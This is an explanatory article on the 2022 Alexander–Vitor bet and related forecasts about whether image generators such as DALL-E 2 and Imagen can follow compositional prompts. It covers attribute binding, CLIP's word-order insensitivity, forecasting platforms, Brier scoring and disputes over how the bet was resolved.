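# Public bets and forecasts on whether image generators can follow compositional prompts

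## Compositional prompts, and how a forecast about them is settled

An image generator is a computer system that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. In spring 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen produced pictures good enough to start a public argument about whether such systems could follow prompts that combine several things in a specified way. Their ability to draw an astronaut or a horse was not in dispute. The argument soon led to bets. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader, Vitor, that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three out of five difficult scenes. Forecasting websites had hosted public questions about AI-made pictures and video since 2019.

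### Same words, different picture

"An astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut" contain the same words, but the word order shows which scene each describes. Readers can easily picture the second scene, though few have ever seen it. This is an example of what philosophers of language call compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Compositionality* (2004) gives the standard version of the principle, that an expression's structure and the meanings of its parts together determine its meaning. Defenders of the principle say it explains why people understand sentences they have never encountered, and why anyone who understands one sentence can usually understand another that rearranges its parts.

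In *Horse rides astronaut* (2022), the psychologist Gary Marcus used a pair of scenes as a test: an astronaut riding a horse, and a horse riding an astronaut. People ride horses all the time, so a program could draw the first scene by something close to keyword matching. To draw the second, it has to work out from the sentence who is riding whom. In the samples Marcus had seen, Imagen drew the ordinary scene well but failed at every attempt on the reversed one.

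A compositional prompt is one that a picture satisfies only if the right objects have the right properties, relations and numbers. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) collects 8,000 such prompts and sorts them by the ability each one tests. Most of the dispute is about three of those abilities. Attribute binding means giving each property to the object that the prompt assigns it to. Asked for "a room with blue curtains and a yellow chair", a generator that is bad at binding may draw yellow curtains and a blue chair. Spatial relations are the positions of objects relative to one another, as in "a girl on the left of a horse". *T2I-CompBench++* pairs that prompt with "a horse on the left of a girl", so that only the order of the nouns differs. Counting means drawing the stated number of each thing, as in "one pear and three knives".

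Riding is slightly different. Huang and colleagues put actions such as holding, wearing and sitting on something in a separate category, because a correct layout isn't enough to show them. They also have a category for complex prompts that combine several demands, where one error makes the whole picture wrong. The scheme is still in use. *CoBind* (2026), a paper on a method for making generators follow prompts more closely, tests colour binding, spatial relations and counting.

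### From noise to picture

A typical image generator of 2022 had a text encoder, which turned the prompt into numbers, and a diffusion process, which used those numbers to turn random noise into a picture. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, Imagen. In training, the system adds noise to a captioned picture, and a neural network learns to recover the clean picture from the noisy one and the caption. Imagen's network was trained on roughly 860 million captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise. The network estimates the clean picture, the system moves a small step towards that estimate, and the cycle repeats until no noise remains. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the system exaggerates the difference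 between them. More exaggeration makes the picture fit the prompt better, but too much gives it garish, unnatural colours. This process produces a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which two further diffusion models enlarge.

Imagen and DALL-E 2 differed mainly in the text encoder. Imagen used the encoder of a language model trained only on text, and Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging this encoder improved the pictures more than enlarging the diffusion model did. DALL-E 2 used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* that DALL-E 2 first converts CLIP's numerical summary of the caption into a summary of a possible picture, then generates the picture from this second summary. They suspected that the second summary does not record which property belongs to which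 object.

Each run starts from fresh noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. A generator that gets a scene right in one picture out of five has about an 89% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten independent tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The outcome of a bet on whether it can draw the scene therefore depends heavily on how many tries it gets.

### Putting a belief on record

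The simplest way to commit to a forecast is a private bet, in which two people agree on a claim, a deadline, the stakes and a judge. The stakes indicate how likely each person thinks the claim is. Someone who risks $60 to win $40 should think it more than 60% likely, while a bet at even stakes shows only that one person puts the chance above 50% and the other puts it below.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks users directly for a probability, which they can revise at any time, and tracks their accuracy. The site combines their forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. If three equally recent forecasts are 80%, 60% and 20%, the community prediction is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the lowest forecast were 1%. For questions about when something will happen, forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates.

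Manifold is a prediction market, where users trade shares in outcomes and the price of a share serves as the probability. They trade in mana, a play money that nobody can exchange for cash, and new users get 1,000 mana free. A Yes share pays 1 mana if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No. If a Yes share costs 0.75 mana, a trader who thinks the true chance is 90% expects to gain 0.15 mana per share, so the trader buys, which pushes the price up.

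Manifold used play money partly for legal reasons. In *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (February 2022), Alexander wrote that prediction markets in the United States could not use real money without clearing nearly impossible regulatory hurdles. Manifold later tried sweepstakes markets as a way around the rules, but in March 2025 it told its investors that it had shut them down and gone back to mana. Its three founders had argued from the start that a scarce currency works even if it buys nothing. One of them, James, explained in the launch announcement that traders who are right keep the means to make further bets, while those who are wrong lose influence over the price.

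### Who decides

"AI will learn to understand prompts" is too vague to bet on, because both sides could claim to have won. Forecasters use the word "operationalization" for turning a vague claim into a test with terms, a date and a judge. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) applies it to the terms that the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote for deciding whether an AI had won gold at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. The answer to that question could depend on how long the AI may work and who marks its answers. For image generators, the terms have to say which generators count, which prompts they face, how many tries they get and how exact the picture must be.

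A question's resolution is the official decision on its outcome. Metaculus treats the resolution criteria almost like a legal contract, and its administrators follow the written text wherever they can. They resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them. Nobody gets a score in either case. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus leaves the decision to a Resolution Council, which is a named person or panel.

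On Manifold, the person who wrote the question decides how it resolves and may use their own judgment. The founders chose this deliberately. James compared forecasters who insist on objective criteria to the drunk who searches under the streetlight because the light is better there, because they end up with narrow questions. He also granted that a creator might be dishonest or might reach a verdict that traders think is wrong. Under Manifold's rules, moderators can correct a blatantly wrong resolution but should leave a debatable one alone if someone could defend it, "even if poorly". According to *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025*, a trader with huge debts in mana tried to escape them by getting a market on the Canadian election resolved wrongly. Others soon reversed the transfers, and the trader ended up about five million mana in debt.

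Even honest judges can find it hard to decide whether an image matches its prompt. For example, they may not agree that a horse is riding an astronaut if it stands behind him with its front hooves on his shoulders. Software offers only limited help. Saharia and colleagues point out that CLIP, a common automatic measure of how well an image matches a text, is bad at counting. They used human raters, and in one experiment asked them whether a caption accurately described an image. The raters could answer "yes" (100 points), "somewhat" (50) or "no" (0), whereas a bet usually allows only yes or no.

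A forecaster who faces a criterion like this has to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology's progress. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a generator will draw the scene correctly by the deadline. If a lenient judge accepts 90% of correct pictures and 20% of flawed ones, the chance of a Yes is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. If a strict judge accepts only 60% of correct pictures and no flawed ones, the chance is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The forecaster's opinion of the generator is the same in both cases, but someone who sees only the 48% could mistake it for doubt about the technology. For the same reason, a market price may jump after a remark by the judge, even on a day when no new generator came out.

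### Scoring the forecast

Once a question has a resolution, the usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing about the event.

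Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. Forecasting 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives a worse average of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast. A scoring rule is "proper" if honest forecasts get the best average score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site ranks its users by another proper rule, based on logarithms, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

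The Metaculus community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. Beating 0.25 by a clear margin takes information. In *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, a mechanical forecast based only on how often earlier questions in the same category had resolved Yes scored 0.247.

These are averages over many questions, because the score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. If one person forecasts 70%, another forecasts 95%, and the event happens, the second scores better, 0.0025 against 0.09, even if 70% was the right probability. If the event had not happened, the 95% forecast would have looked foolish, yet a person who is right to say 95% should still expect to miss one time in twenty. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, says it takes around 100 questions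 to tell skill from lucky guesses.

Even 100 questions may be too few to tell two forecasters apart. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Nikos Bosse simulated a perfect forecaster against one whose probabilities contained random errors. For one size of error, a standard statistical test on 100 questions detected the difference in fewer than half of the runs. A commenter replied that this might only mean the two forecasters were close in skill, which is fair, but competing forecasters often are close. The outcomes of questions about image generators also tend to be correlated. One better model can settle a dozen of them in the same week, so twelve correct forecasts may reflect only one correct judgment.

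## Spring 2022: tests of DALL-E 2 and the argument over its failures

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but gave few outsiders access. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had access and shared it with Marcus and another computer scientist, Ernest Davis. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) describes the ten pictures the system drew for each of fourteen prompts, all much harder than the ones people were showing off online. At least one picture was fully correct for five of the prompts, but no prompt had all ten correct.

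One prompt described a flowery red basketball in front of a blue one "with a similar pattern". Most of the pictures left something out, and one was correct. For "a pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring", eight pictures had the ring but only one had seven pieces, and Marcus and colleagues doubted that all seven could have come from a single pear. Another prompt had a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. (The first version said "tug-of-war", and OpenAI's content filter rejected it, probably because of the word "war".) All ten pictures contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some creature with many legs, but none showed more than one of the relations between them correctly.

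The results for the other prompts were similar. DALL-E 2 nearly always drew the two or three objects that a prompt named. A property such as a colour usually appeared somewhere in the picture, but not always on the right object.

According to Marcus and colleagues, whether five out of fourteen is a good score depends on what the system is for. An illustrator who can choose from ten or a hundred candidates cares only about the best one. Safety-critical work requires a much higher standard. A generator that gets a prompt right in one picture out of ten will usually succeed at least once in ten tries, but it has only a one in ten billion chance of getting all ten right. Alexander and Vitor used the illustrator's standard, best of ten, in the terms of their bet that June.

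### Simple relations and grammar

The fourteen earlier prompts were too long to show which demands caused the failures, and the people who wrote them also graded the results. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, the Harvard psychologists Conwell and Ullman (2022) used prompts as short as "a box on a knife". They chose fifteen relations: eight physical ones, such as in, under and tied to, and seven involving an agent, such as pushing, kicking and helping. For each relation they drew five pairs, largely at random, from a list of six objects and six agents, which gave 75 prompts. They kept the first 18 pictures that DALL-E 2 produced for each prompt, 1,350 in all. Each of 169 participants then looked at the pictures for ten of the prompts and clicked on every picture that matched.

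On average, participants accepted a picture 22% of the time. The rate was lower for physical relations (17%) than for relations with an agent (28%), and the highest rate for any single relation was 42%, for touching. Conwell and Ullman suspected that some of the better scores were partly due to generous judging. For example, someone who sees one robot touching another under the caption "a robot helping a robot" might accept the picture because the first robot could be helping.

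The acceptance rate for touching also varied widely with the objects, at 87% for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Similarly, DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but failed to draw a cup on a spoon. If it had learned what "touching" and "in" mean, the choice of objects should have mattered much less. Conwell and Ullman concluded that its successes probably came from training on many pictures of spoons in cups, but they could not check this because OpenAI had not published the training data. Monkeys and iguanas may also be harder to draw in contact, so the comparison is only suggestive.

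A sceptic would have been unwise to bet on simple relations like these under a best-of-ten rule. If 22% of pictures are right, ten independent tries produce at least one success 92% of the time. Even the prompt with the monkey and the iguana, at 11%, would succeed 69% of the time. The odds fall when a prompt combines several demands. If each of three demands is met in 22% of pictures, independently of the others, about 1% of pictures meet all three, and ten tries produce a success only about 10% of the time.

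That autumn Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested DALL-E 2's grammar. They chose eight constructions that young children master, including passives, negation, comparatives and clauses joined by "and". They wrote five prompts or sets of prompts for each construction and scored the pictures themselves. Their scores averaged 5% for passives, 20% for joined clauses, 25% for negation and 50% for ambiguous sentences, the best category. For "the plate was broken by the woman", no picture contained a woman. For "the man is drinking water and the woman is drinking orange juice", every picture gave the man orange juice.

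Leivada and colleagues interpreted this as a qualitative difference between human language processing and current AI, but their data also allow a more modest interpretation. The prompt about a woman eating a red apple and a man eating a green one has the same structure as the drinks prompt and scored 100%, so the word "and" cannot have been the whole problem. They also tested only five prompts per construction, which is very few. Their comparison with children relies on earlier research into how children learn language, and the children in that research were not given the same task.

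*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) provided the best-controlled evidence by comparing prompts with nearly identical controls. All twelve pictures for "a fish and a gold ingot" contained a golden fish. None did when the word "gold" was removed, so DALL-E 2 wasn't simply drawing golden fish by default. Across six such pairs, a property spread to the wrong object in 97% of pictures, against 15% for the controls. DALL-E 2 also often drew both meanings of an ambiguous word at once. Given "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", it drew the animal and a baseball bat in eleven pictures out of twelve. Rassin and colleagues picked their prompts to bring out the effect, so these percentages don't show how often ordinary users met it.

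### How CLIP could lose the word order

Rassin and colleagues could not tell whether the fault lay in the text encoder or in the part that generates the image. DALL-E 2's developers already suspected CLIP, which has one encoder for text and one for pictures. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers. CLIP is trained on batches of captioned pictures. It computes a similarity score for every possible pairing of picture and caption in a batch, and training adjusts both encoders so that each picture scores higher with its own caption than with any other.

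Suppose a batch contains a photo of a horse eating grass, and the other captions are about a birthday cake, a bridge and a football match. The words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find the right caption. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "the grass is eating the horse", and such captions are rare on web pages. Training therefore does little to make the encoders record who is eating whom, or which of two objects is red.

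If CLIP produces almost the same numbers for "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube", the diffusion model gets almost the same instructions for both. Ramesh and colleagues foresaw this problem. They kept a second route that fed the caption to the diffusion model through a separate encoder, hoping it would supply what CLIP missed, but it helped very little.

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a matching test published the same month, gave direct evidence about CLIP. It has 400 items, each with two pictures and two captions. Both captions use the same words in a different order, as in "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model earns the text score on an item if it picks the right caption for both pictures, and the image score if it picks the right picture for both captions. It earns the group score only if it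 does both.

A model that guesses at random gets 25% on both the text score and the image score, because each requires two 50-50 guesses to be right. It gets one in six on the group score, because the two correct pairings must receive the two highest of the four similarity scores, and there are six ways to choose two things out of four.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
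| Human raters | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8% |

CLIP did worse than chance on two of the three scores, roughly as one should expect from a model that is largely insensitive to word order. A model that ignored order completely would process the two captions identically. It would match both to the same picture and so get the image score wrong on every item, whereas random guessing would get some items right.

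Winoground is a small test, and some of its items require more than attention to word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites a later analysis which found that 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual or barely grammatical text.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a test with more than 50,000 items. When CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one with the properties swapped ("the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door"), it was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also shuffled the words in the captions of two standard collections of captioned pictures and had several models match captions with pictures. Most of the models did only slightly worse than with the original captions,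 so a model can do well at the kind of task CLIP trains on without using word order.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then trained CLIP further, adding rearranged captions as wrong answers. Its accuracy on relations rose from 63% to 81%, and on properties from 62% to 71%. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the fault shrank once training penalized it. But some of the gain may have come from the new wrong answers closely resembling the ones in the test.

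Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained simple classifiers to identify the colour of a given object in a two-object scene from CLIP's embeddings, the numbers it uses to represent a text or picture. With text embeddings, the classifiers were right at least 99% of the time. But CLIP itself scored only between 50% and 56% when choosing between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped for the same kind of scene. This suggests that the embeddings contain the information but that it gets lost when CLIP compares a text with a picture. The 99% is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifiers still scored 85% with a text encoder that Koishigarina and colleagues had trained to recognize colours without linking them to objects.

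*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) found that CLIP was no better than chance at attribute binding, but that Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, sometimes succeeded. The explanation that CLIP's encoder discards the information about which property belongs to which object, and that nothing downstream can recover it, is therefore too strong. Developers still run into the problem, however. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) blames CLIP-based text encoders for properties leaking between objects in its own images.

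### A horse on an astronaut

The CLIP explanation gave forecasters in 2022 a reason for optimism, because engineers could replace a faulty component and Imagen already worked without CLIP. But Imagen failed Marcus's reversed prompt, and CLIP could not have caused that failure.

When Marcus pointed this out on Twitter in May, other researchers offered explanations. Joscha Bach joked that Imagen might have had the wrong training set. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, suggested that Imagen had enough common sense to reject the request. Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, then got Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut by wording the prompt differently. Marcus thought this refuted all the rival explanations, because if Imagen could draw the scene, the problem had to be in how it connected the words to the picture.

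Neyshabur's picture shows that Imagen could draw the scene. It is weaker evidence against a bias towards familiar scenes, because a more explicit prompt can overcome a strong bias without removing it. People have a similar bias. Someone who hears "the horse rode the astronaut" may well assume the speaker mixed up the words.

Marcus admitted that he had little evidence, because Google had not let him use Imagen. He worked from pictures that other people had published, and compared this to reading tea leaves. He also pointed to the design of Imagen and DALL-E 2, which both take in a prompt as a string of words and have no step that works out its grammatical structure. He saw no reason to expect such a system to be fully sensitive to grammar.

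### Flaws to fix, or the wrong approach

Alexander ran into the same kind of failure when he tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problems within months. Vitor disagreed in the comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, saying that truly solving the problems looked "AI-complete" (about as hard as building human-level AI), and offered to bet on it.

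Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022) that he accepted mostly because he thought the argument about AI in general kept repeating the same pattern. A company releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds easy tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model of the same kind does those tasks, and the critics find new ones.

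As evidence, Alexander went back to two lists of failures that Marcus had published about OpenAI's text models. GPT-2 had failed the nine prompts on the first list. For example, it added one trophy to two and got five, and it wrote that someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Alexander gave the same prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried a similar prompt alongside each one, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's published examples. The second list had six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, including one where it wrote that a person died after drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it. The advanced version scored 4.5 out of six. Alexander expected the same to happen with pictures. He thought that in a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3, much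 bigger but otherwise basically no different, and that it would solve all these problems.

Alexander's marking was open to dispute. When the model wrote that a native of Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish, he argued that this was a natural continuation of the sentence, then reworded the prompt and got "English". But Marcus had criticized Imagen for exactly this sensitivity to wording.

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that any given example had become more likely to come out right, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he argued that single examples could not settle whether the general weakness had gone, which was what mattered. He thought it remained because the models still had no real understanding of the physical and social world, so he and Davis could easily find new ways to break them.

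Davis also objected that Alexander had tested only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could see improvements but not backsliding. If two equally good models each answer any question correctly 60% of the time, at random, someone who tests the second only on the first one's failures will see it get 60% of them right, and may conclude that it has fixed most of its predecessor's mistakes. Davis went through the full set of questions behind the second list and found a much smaller improvement. The newer model gave fewer wacky answers and no longer made some of the old mistakes, but some of its answers were worse.

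Marcus also proposed a bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander turned it down in a second post on Astral Codex Ten because he expected Marcus to win. He asked why the failures of small models should count against large ones. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and GPT-3 had about a hundred billion. He put the human brain at a hundred trillion, a figure he called irresponsible. GPT-3 reasoned better than GPT-2 but worse than a person, and he argued that this result, from a model a thousand times smaller than the brain, was no evidence that growth would stop helping. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a world-model.

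In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had never claimed to have proved anything. He argued that companies had given scaling a very well-funded trial, and that the remaining failures were evidence that researchers should seriously consider other approaches. He favoured systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He put the chance that human-level AI would need a paradigm shift at 90% and the chance that it would need symbols at 80%. He read Alexander's figures as 60% and 34%.

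Alexander and Marcus were closer than their tone suggested, since Alexander also thought a paradigm shift was more likely than not. They hardly disagreed about DALL-E 2's particular mistakes either. Alexander expected the next version to fix them, and he doubted that Marcus wanted to dispute that. Vitor, however, thought that fixing them properly would take something close to human-level AI. A bet on a few fixed prompts could test that claim, but it would be a much weaker test of Marcus's claim that new failures would keep turning up.

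## June to September 2022: the bet, the early claim of victory and its withdrawal

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Vitor argued that DALL-E 2 made mistakes because systems like it have no internal model of the world, and some prompts can't be understood without one. Vitor thought language models had the same defect and did well only with vague, open-ended requests, such as for poetry or a fanciful story. Vitor called the problem "AI-complete" and asked for ideas on how to turn that claim into a bet.

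Alexander first offered to bet $100 on a single picture. He predicted that before 2025 an AI would produce the stained-glass scene that DALL-E 2 had got wrong, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The deadline was a compromise, later than the "few months" Alexander had thought possible but probably earlier than the arrival of human-level AI, the timeline Vitor's claim implied.

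Vitor wanted a day or two to consider whether one picture would test the real disagreement, then accepted on the condition that the bet use five prompts of similar complexity from different domains. Alexander would need three to win. Vitor also wanted the prompts to combine ideas in different ways, for example by describing two objects that each have two properties and interact.

### The terms

Alexander then set out the full terms. The test would take place on 1 June 2025, using the best image generator at the time, which Alexander could choose. It would make ten pictures for each prompt, as DALL-E 2 did. A prompt would count as passed if at least one of the ten showed the scene "correct in every particular". Alexander would win with three or more passes, and Vitor would win otherwise. The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog.

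If the two bettors disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for essays on scaling up AI, would judge, with someone called Cassander in reserve. If neither bettor could get access to the best generator or find someone to run the prompts, they would look at the company's public demonstrations, which Alexander assumed would be rigged, and the loser would pay only if both agreed that one of them was obviously right.

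Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output and that later checked the results, gave the stake as $3,000 without explaining the figure. This is probably a mistake, because the original terms set the stake at $100, and Alexander asked Vitor for $100 when he won in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

Each of the five prompts combined a style, a setting and a scene. The fourth, for example, was "A 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick."

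| Style | Setting | Scene | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass | Library | A woman with a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth | Relations: raven on shoulder, key in the raven's mouth |
| Oil painting | Factory | A man looking at a cat wearing a top hat | Binding: the hat goes on the cat |
| Digital art | Desert | A child riding a llama with a bell on its tail | Relations: bell on tail |
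| 3D render | Space | An astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick | Binding: the lipstick goes on the fox |
| Pixel art | Cathedral | A farmer holding a red basketball | Binding: the ball is red |

The cat, fox and basketball prompts mainly test attribute binding, while the raven and llama prompts mainly test relations, though the binding prompts also contain a relation such as holding or looking at. The cat and fox prompts are hard because men wear top hats and people wear lipstick far more often than animals do, so a generator that defaults to familiar pictures will put the hat or lipstick on the wrong character.

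None of the prompts gives a number, so they don't test counting, which was one of DALL-E 2's weak points in the spring. They also don't reverse the usual roles of rider and mount, as Marcus's horse riding an astronaut does, since the child rides the llama. And no prompt has the structure of Vitor's own example, which gives two properties to each of two objects. Alexander could therefore win even if the generator could do none of these things.

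The terms also didn't settle whether a picture would count if it followed a prompt's grammar but not its obvious intention. A reader asked about this after Alexander publicized the bet. A man wearing a top hat while looking at a cat fits the second prompt, and an astronaut wearing lipstick fits the fourth. The first could even describe a library with a shoulder. The question came up again in September.

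### How good a generator had to be

The best-of-ten rule makes the bet much easier to win than it may look. If each picture is fully correct with probability p, the chance that all ten are wrong is (1 − p)¹⁰, so the chance of passing a prompt is

P(pass) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

For a generator that gets one picture in ten right, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To win, it has to pass three, four or all five prompts. Adding up those cases gives

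10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ ≈ 0.77

A generator that is wrong nine times out of ten would therefore win the bet for Alexander about 77% of the time.

| Pictures fully correct | Chance of passing one prompt | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A generator that gets 6.7% of its pictures right has an even chance of winning the bet. If the rule had required all ten pictures to be right, it would have needed to get 93.3% right. A generator that got 90% right would have had only a 35% chance of passing a prompt and a 23% chance of winning. The best-of-ten rule is an odd match for Vitor's claim about truly solving the problem.

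The calculation assumes that the ten pictures are independent and that the five prompts are equally hard. The first assumption is reasonable for a given generator and prompt, because each picture starts from fresh noise. The second is much more doubtful. Suppose the average success rate is still 10%, but the generator can never draw two of the scenes and draws each of the other three correctly one time in six. It then has to pass all three, so its chance of winning falls from 77% to 59%. If it can draw only two of the scenes, it can't win.

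The phrase "correct in every particular" also made the bet harder. A picture of the fox needs the right style, an astronaut, a fox, outer space, the astronaut holding the fox, and lipstick on the fox. If a generator gets each of five such details right 60% of the time, independently, fewer than 8% of its pictures have all five. It would still win the bet about 60% of the time, so a winning generator could be very unreliable.

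### Three out of five

In September 2022, without waiting until 2025, Alexander announced that he had already won in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on Astral Codex Ten. He had tested the prompts on several generators with help from researchers, company employees and beta testers. He gave DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, a new generator from Stability AI, zero out of five each. Parti, a second generator from Google, got two, and Imagen got three. He had forgotten to test Midjourney, another popular generator, but a reader did, and it also scored zero.

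Some of these scores were close. Alexander could have been lenient and given DALL-E 2 credit for the farmer prompt, but it had drawn the farmer in front of a cathedral instead of inside one. Parti got a third prompt right in its eleventh picture, but only the first ten counted.

Imagen passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. It failed the fox and library prompts, though for the library it did make the whole picture look like stained glass, whereas DALL-E 2 had sometimes drawn a library with a stained-glass window. Alexander called the result "some evidence" that ordinary progress and larger models were enough to improve compositionality, but he didn't say that Imagen had fully mastered it. Google had announced Imagen in May, so he thought it had probably been this good before he and Vitor made the bet.

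The bet's terms described a test on a fixed date and had no provision for an early win. That might not have mattered much, since the best generator of 2025 was unlikely to be worse than Imagen. A bigger problem was that Alexander had replaced every human in the prompts with a robot, because Google didn't let Imagen depict people.

He thought using robots had made the farmer prompt harder. The best picture showed a robot in a little hat. He counted it as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", reasoning that Imagen would have managed a farmer if it hadn't also had to draw a robot. In 2025 he wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to the robots. Days later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, he reported Vitor's complaint that he had changed the terms slightly and claimed victory without asking. He accepted the complaint and apologized.

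In the comments on the Astral Codex Ten post, readers pointed out that using robots might have made the cat prompt easier. Many pictures show men in top hats and few show robots in them, so a generator would be less likely to put the hat on a robot instead of the cat. Two readers tested this. One gave DALL-E 2 the robot version and got eight pictures, all with the hat on the robot. The other used DALL-E mini, a much weaker generator, and said in separate sentences that the cat was wearing the hat. When the scene included a man, he wore the hat in all nine pictures. When it included a robot instead, the robot wore the hat in only two, and two others were fully correct. So the substitution made the prompt easier for at least one generator, though DALL-E 2 still got it wrong.

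Most readers who scored Imagen's pictures gave it between one and one and a half out of five. They generally accepted the cat picture, but many couldn't find a bell on the llama's tail, and several questioned whether the last robot was a farmer.

Vitor disputed the llama and the farmer as well, and argued that using robots instead of humans lowered the standard for "holding" too, because people will accept a robot holding a basketball in ways that no human could. Vitor wasn't conceding yet, but admitted that this might only be "dragging out the inevitable for a few months". The pictures had shifted Vitor's expectations a fair amount, but not the underlying view. Vitor also now thought that one correct picture in ten was too lenient, but was willing to keep that term.

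### Other offers

Another reader proposed a stricter bet, objecting that Imagen could have got the cat right by luck, because robots are often in factories and hats are usually on heads. In this version, a robot in a corn field would look at a cat with a top hat floating over its back, and a robot child would hover in front of a llama with a bell stuck to its left front leg. Eight pictures out of ten would have to be right. The reader offered to bet that no image generator would manage this by 2027 but named no stake, and nobody accepted.

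Both changes would have made success more informative. Hats don't usually float over cats' backs, so a generator can't produce that image by copying familiar pictures. Under an eight-in-ten rule, a generator needs a success rate of about 74% for an even chance of passing a prompt, compared with 6.7% under Alexander's rule.

Other commenters were confident that the models would succeed. One scored Imagen at one and a half, but would have bet as much as possible, at even odds, that Alexander would win to nearly everyone's satisfaction by 2025. Another, who signed as Emad from Stability AI, predicted that larger models would probably get all five prompts within three to six months. That seems to have been too optimistic, since the better of the two generators that Surge AI tested in January 2024 passed only two.

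In the year's best-known wager on AI, which wasn't about pictures, Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that human-level AI would not arrive by 2029. Colleagues soon raised the sum to $500,000, but Musk didn't accept. According to the entry on *Gary Marcus* in an online archive of Alexander's blog, Marcus listed five tasks, and Musk would win if an AI could do three of them. The format was the same as in Alexander's bet, but the tasks were far harder, such as reading a novel and answering complicated questions about it.

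### What Surge AI's raters saw

Settling the argument over Imagen's pictures required judges who had no stake in it, and Surge AI had a workforce of them. Its founder, Edwin Chen, was optimistic about AI and expected future generators to get the five prompts right soon, so the company had no obvious reason to want Alexander to lose.

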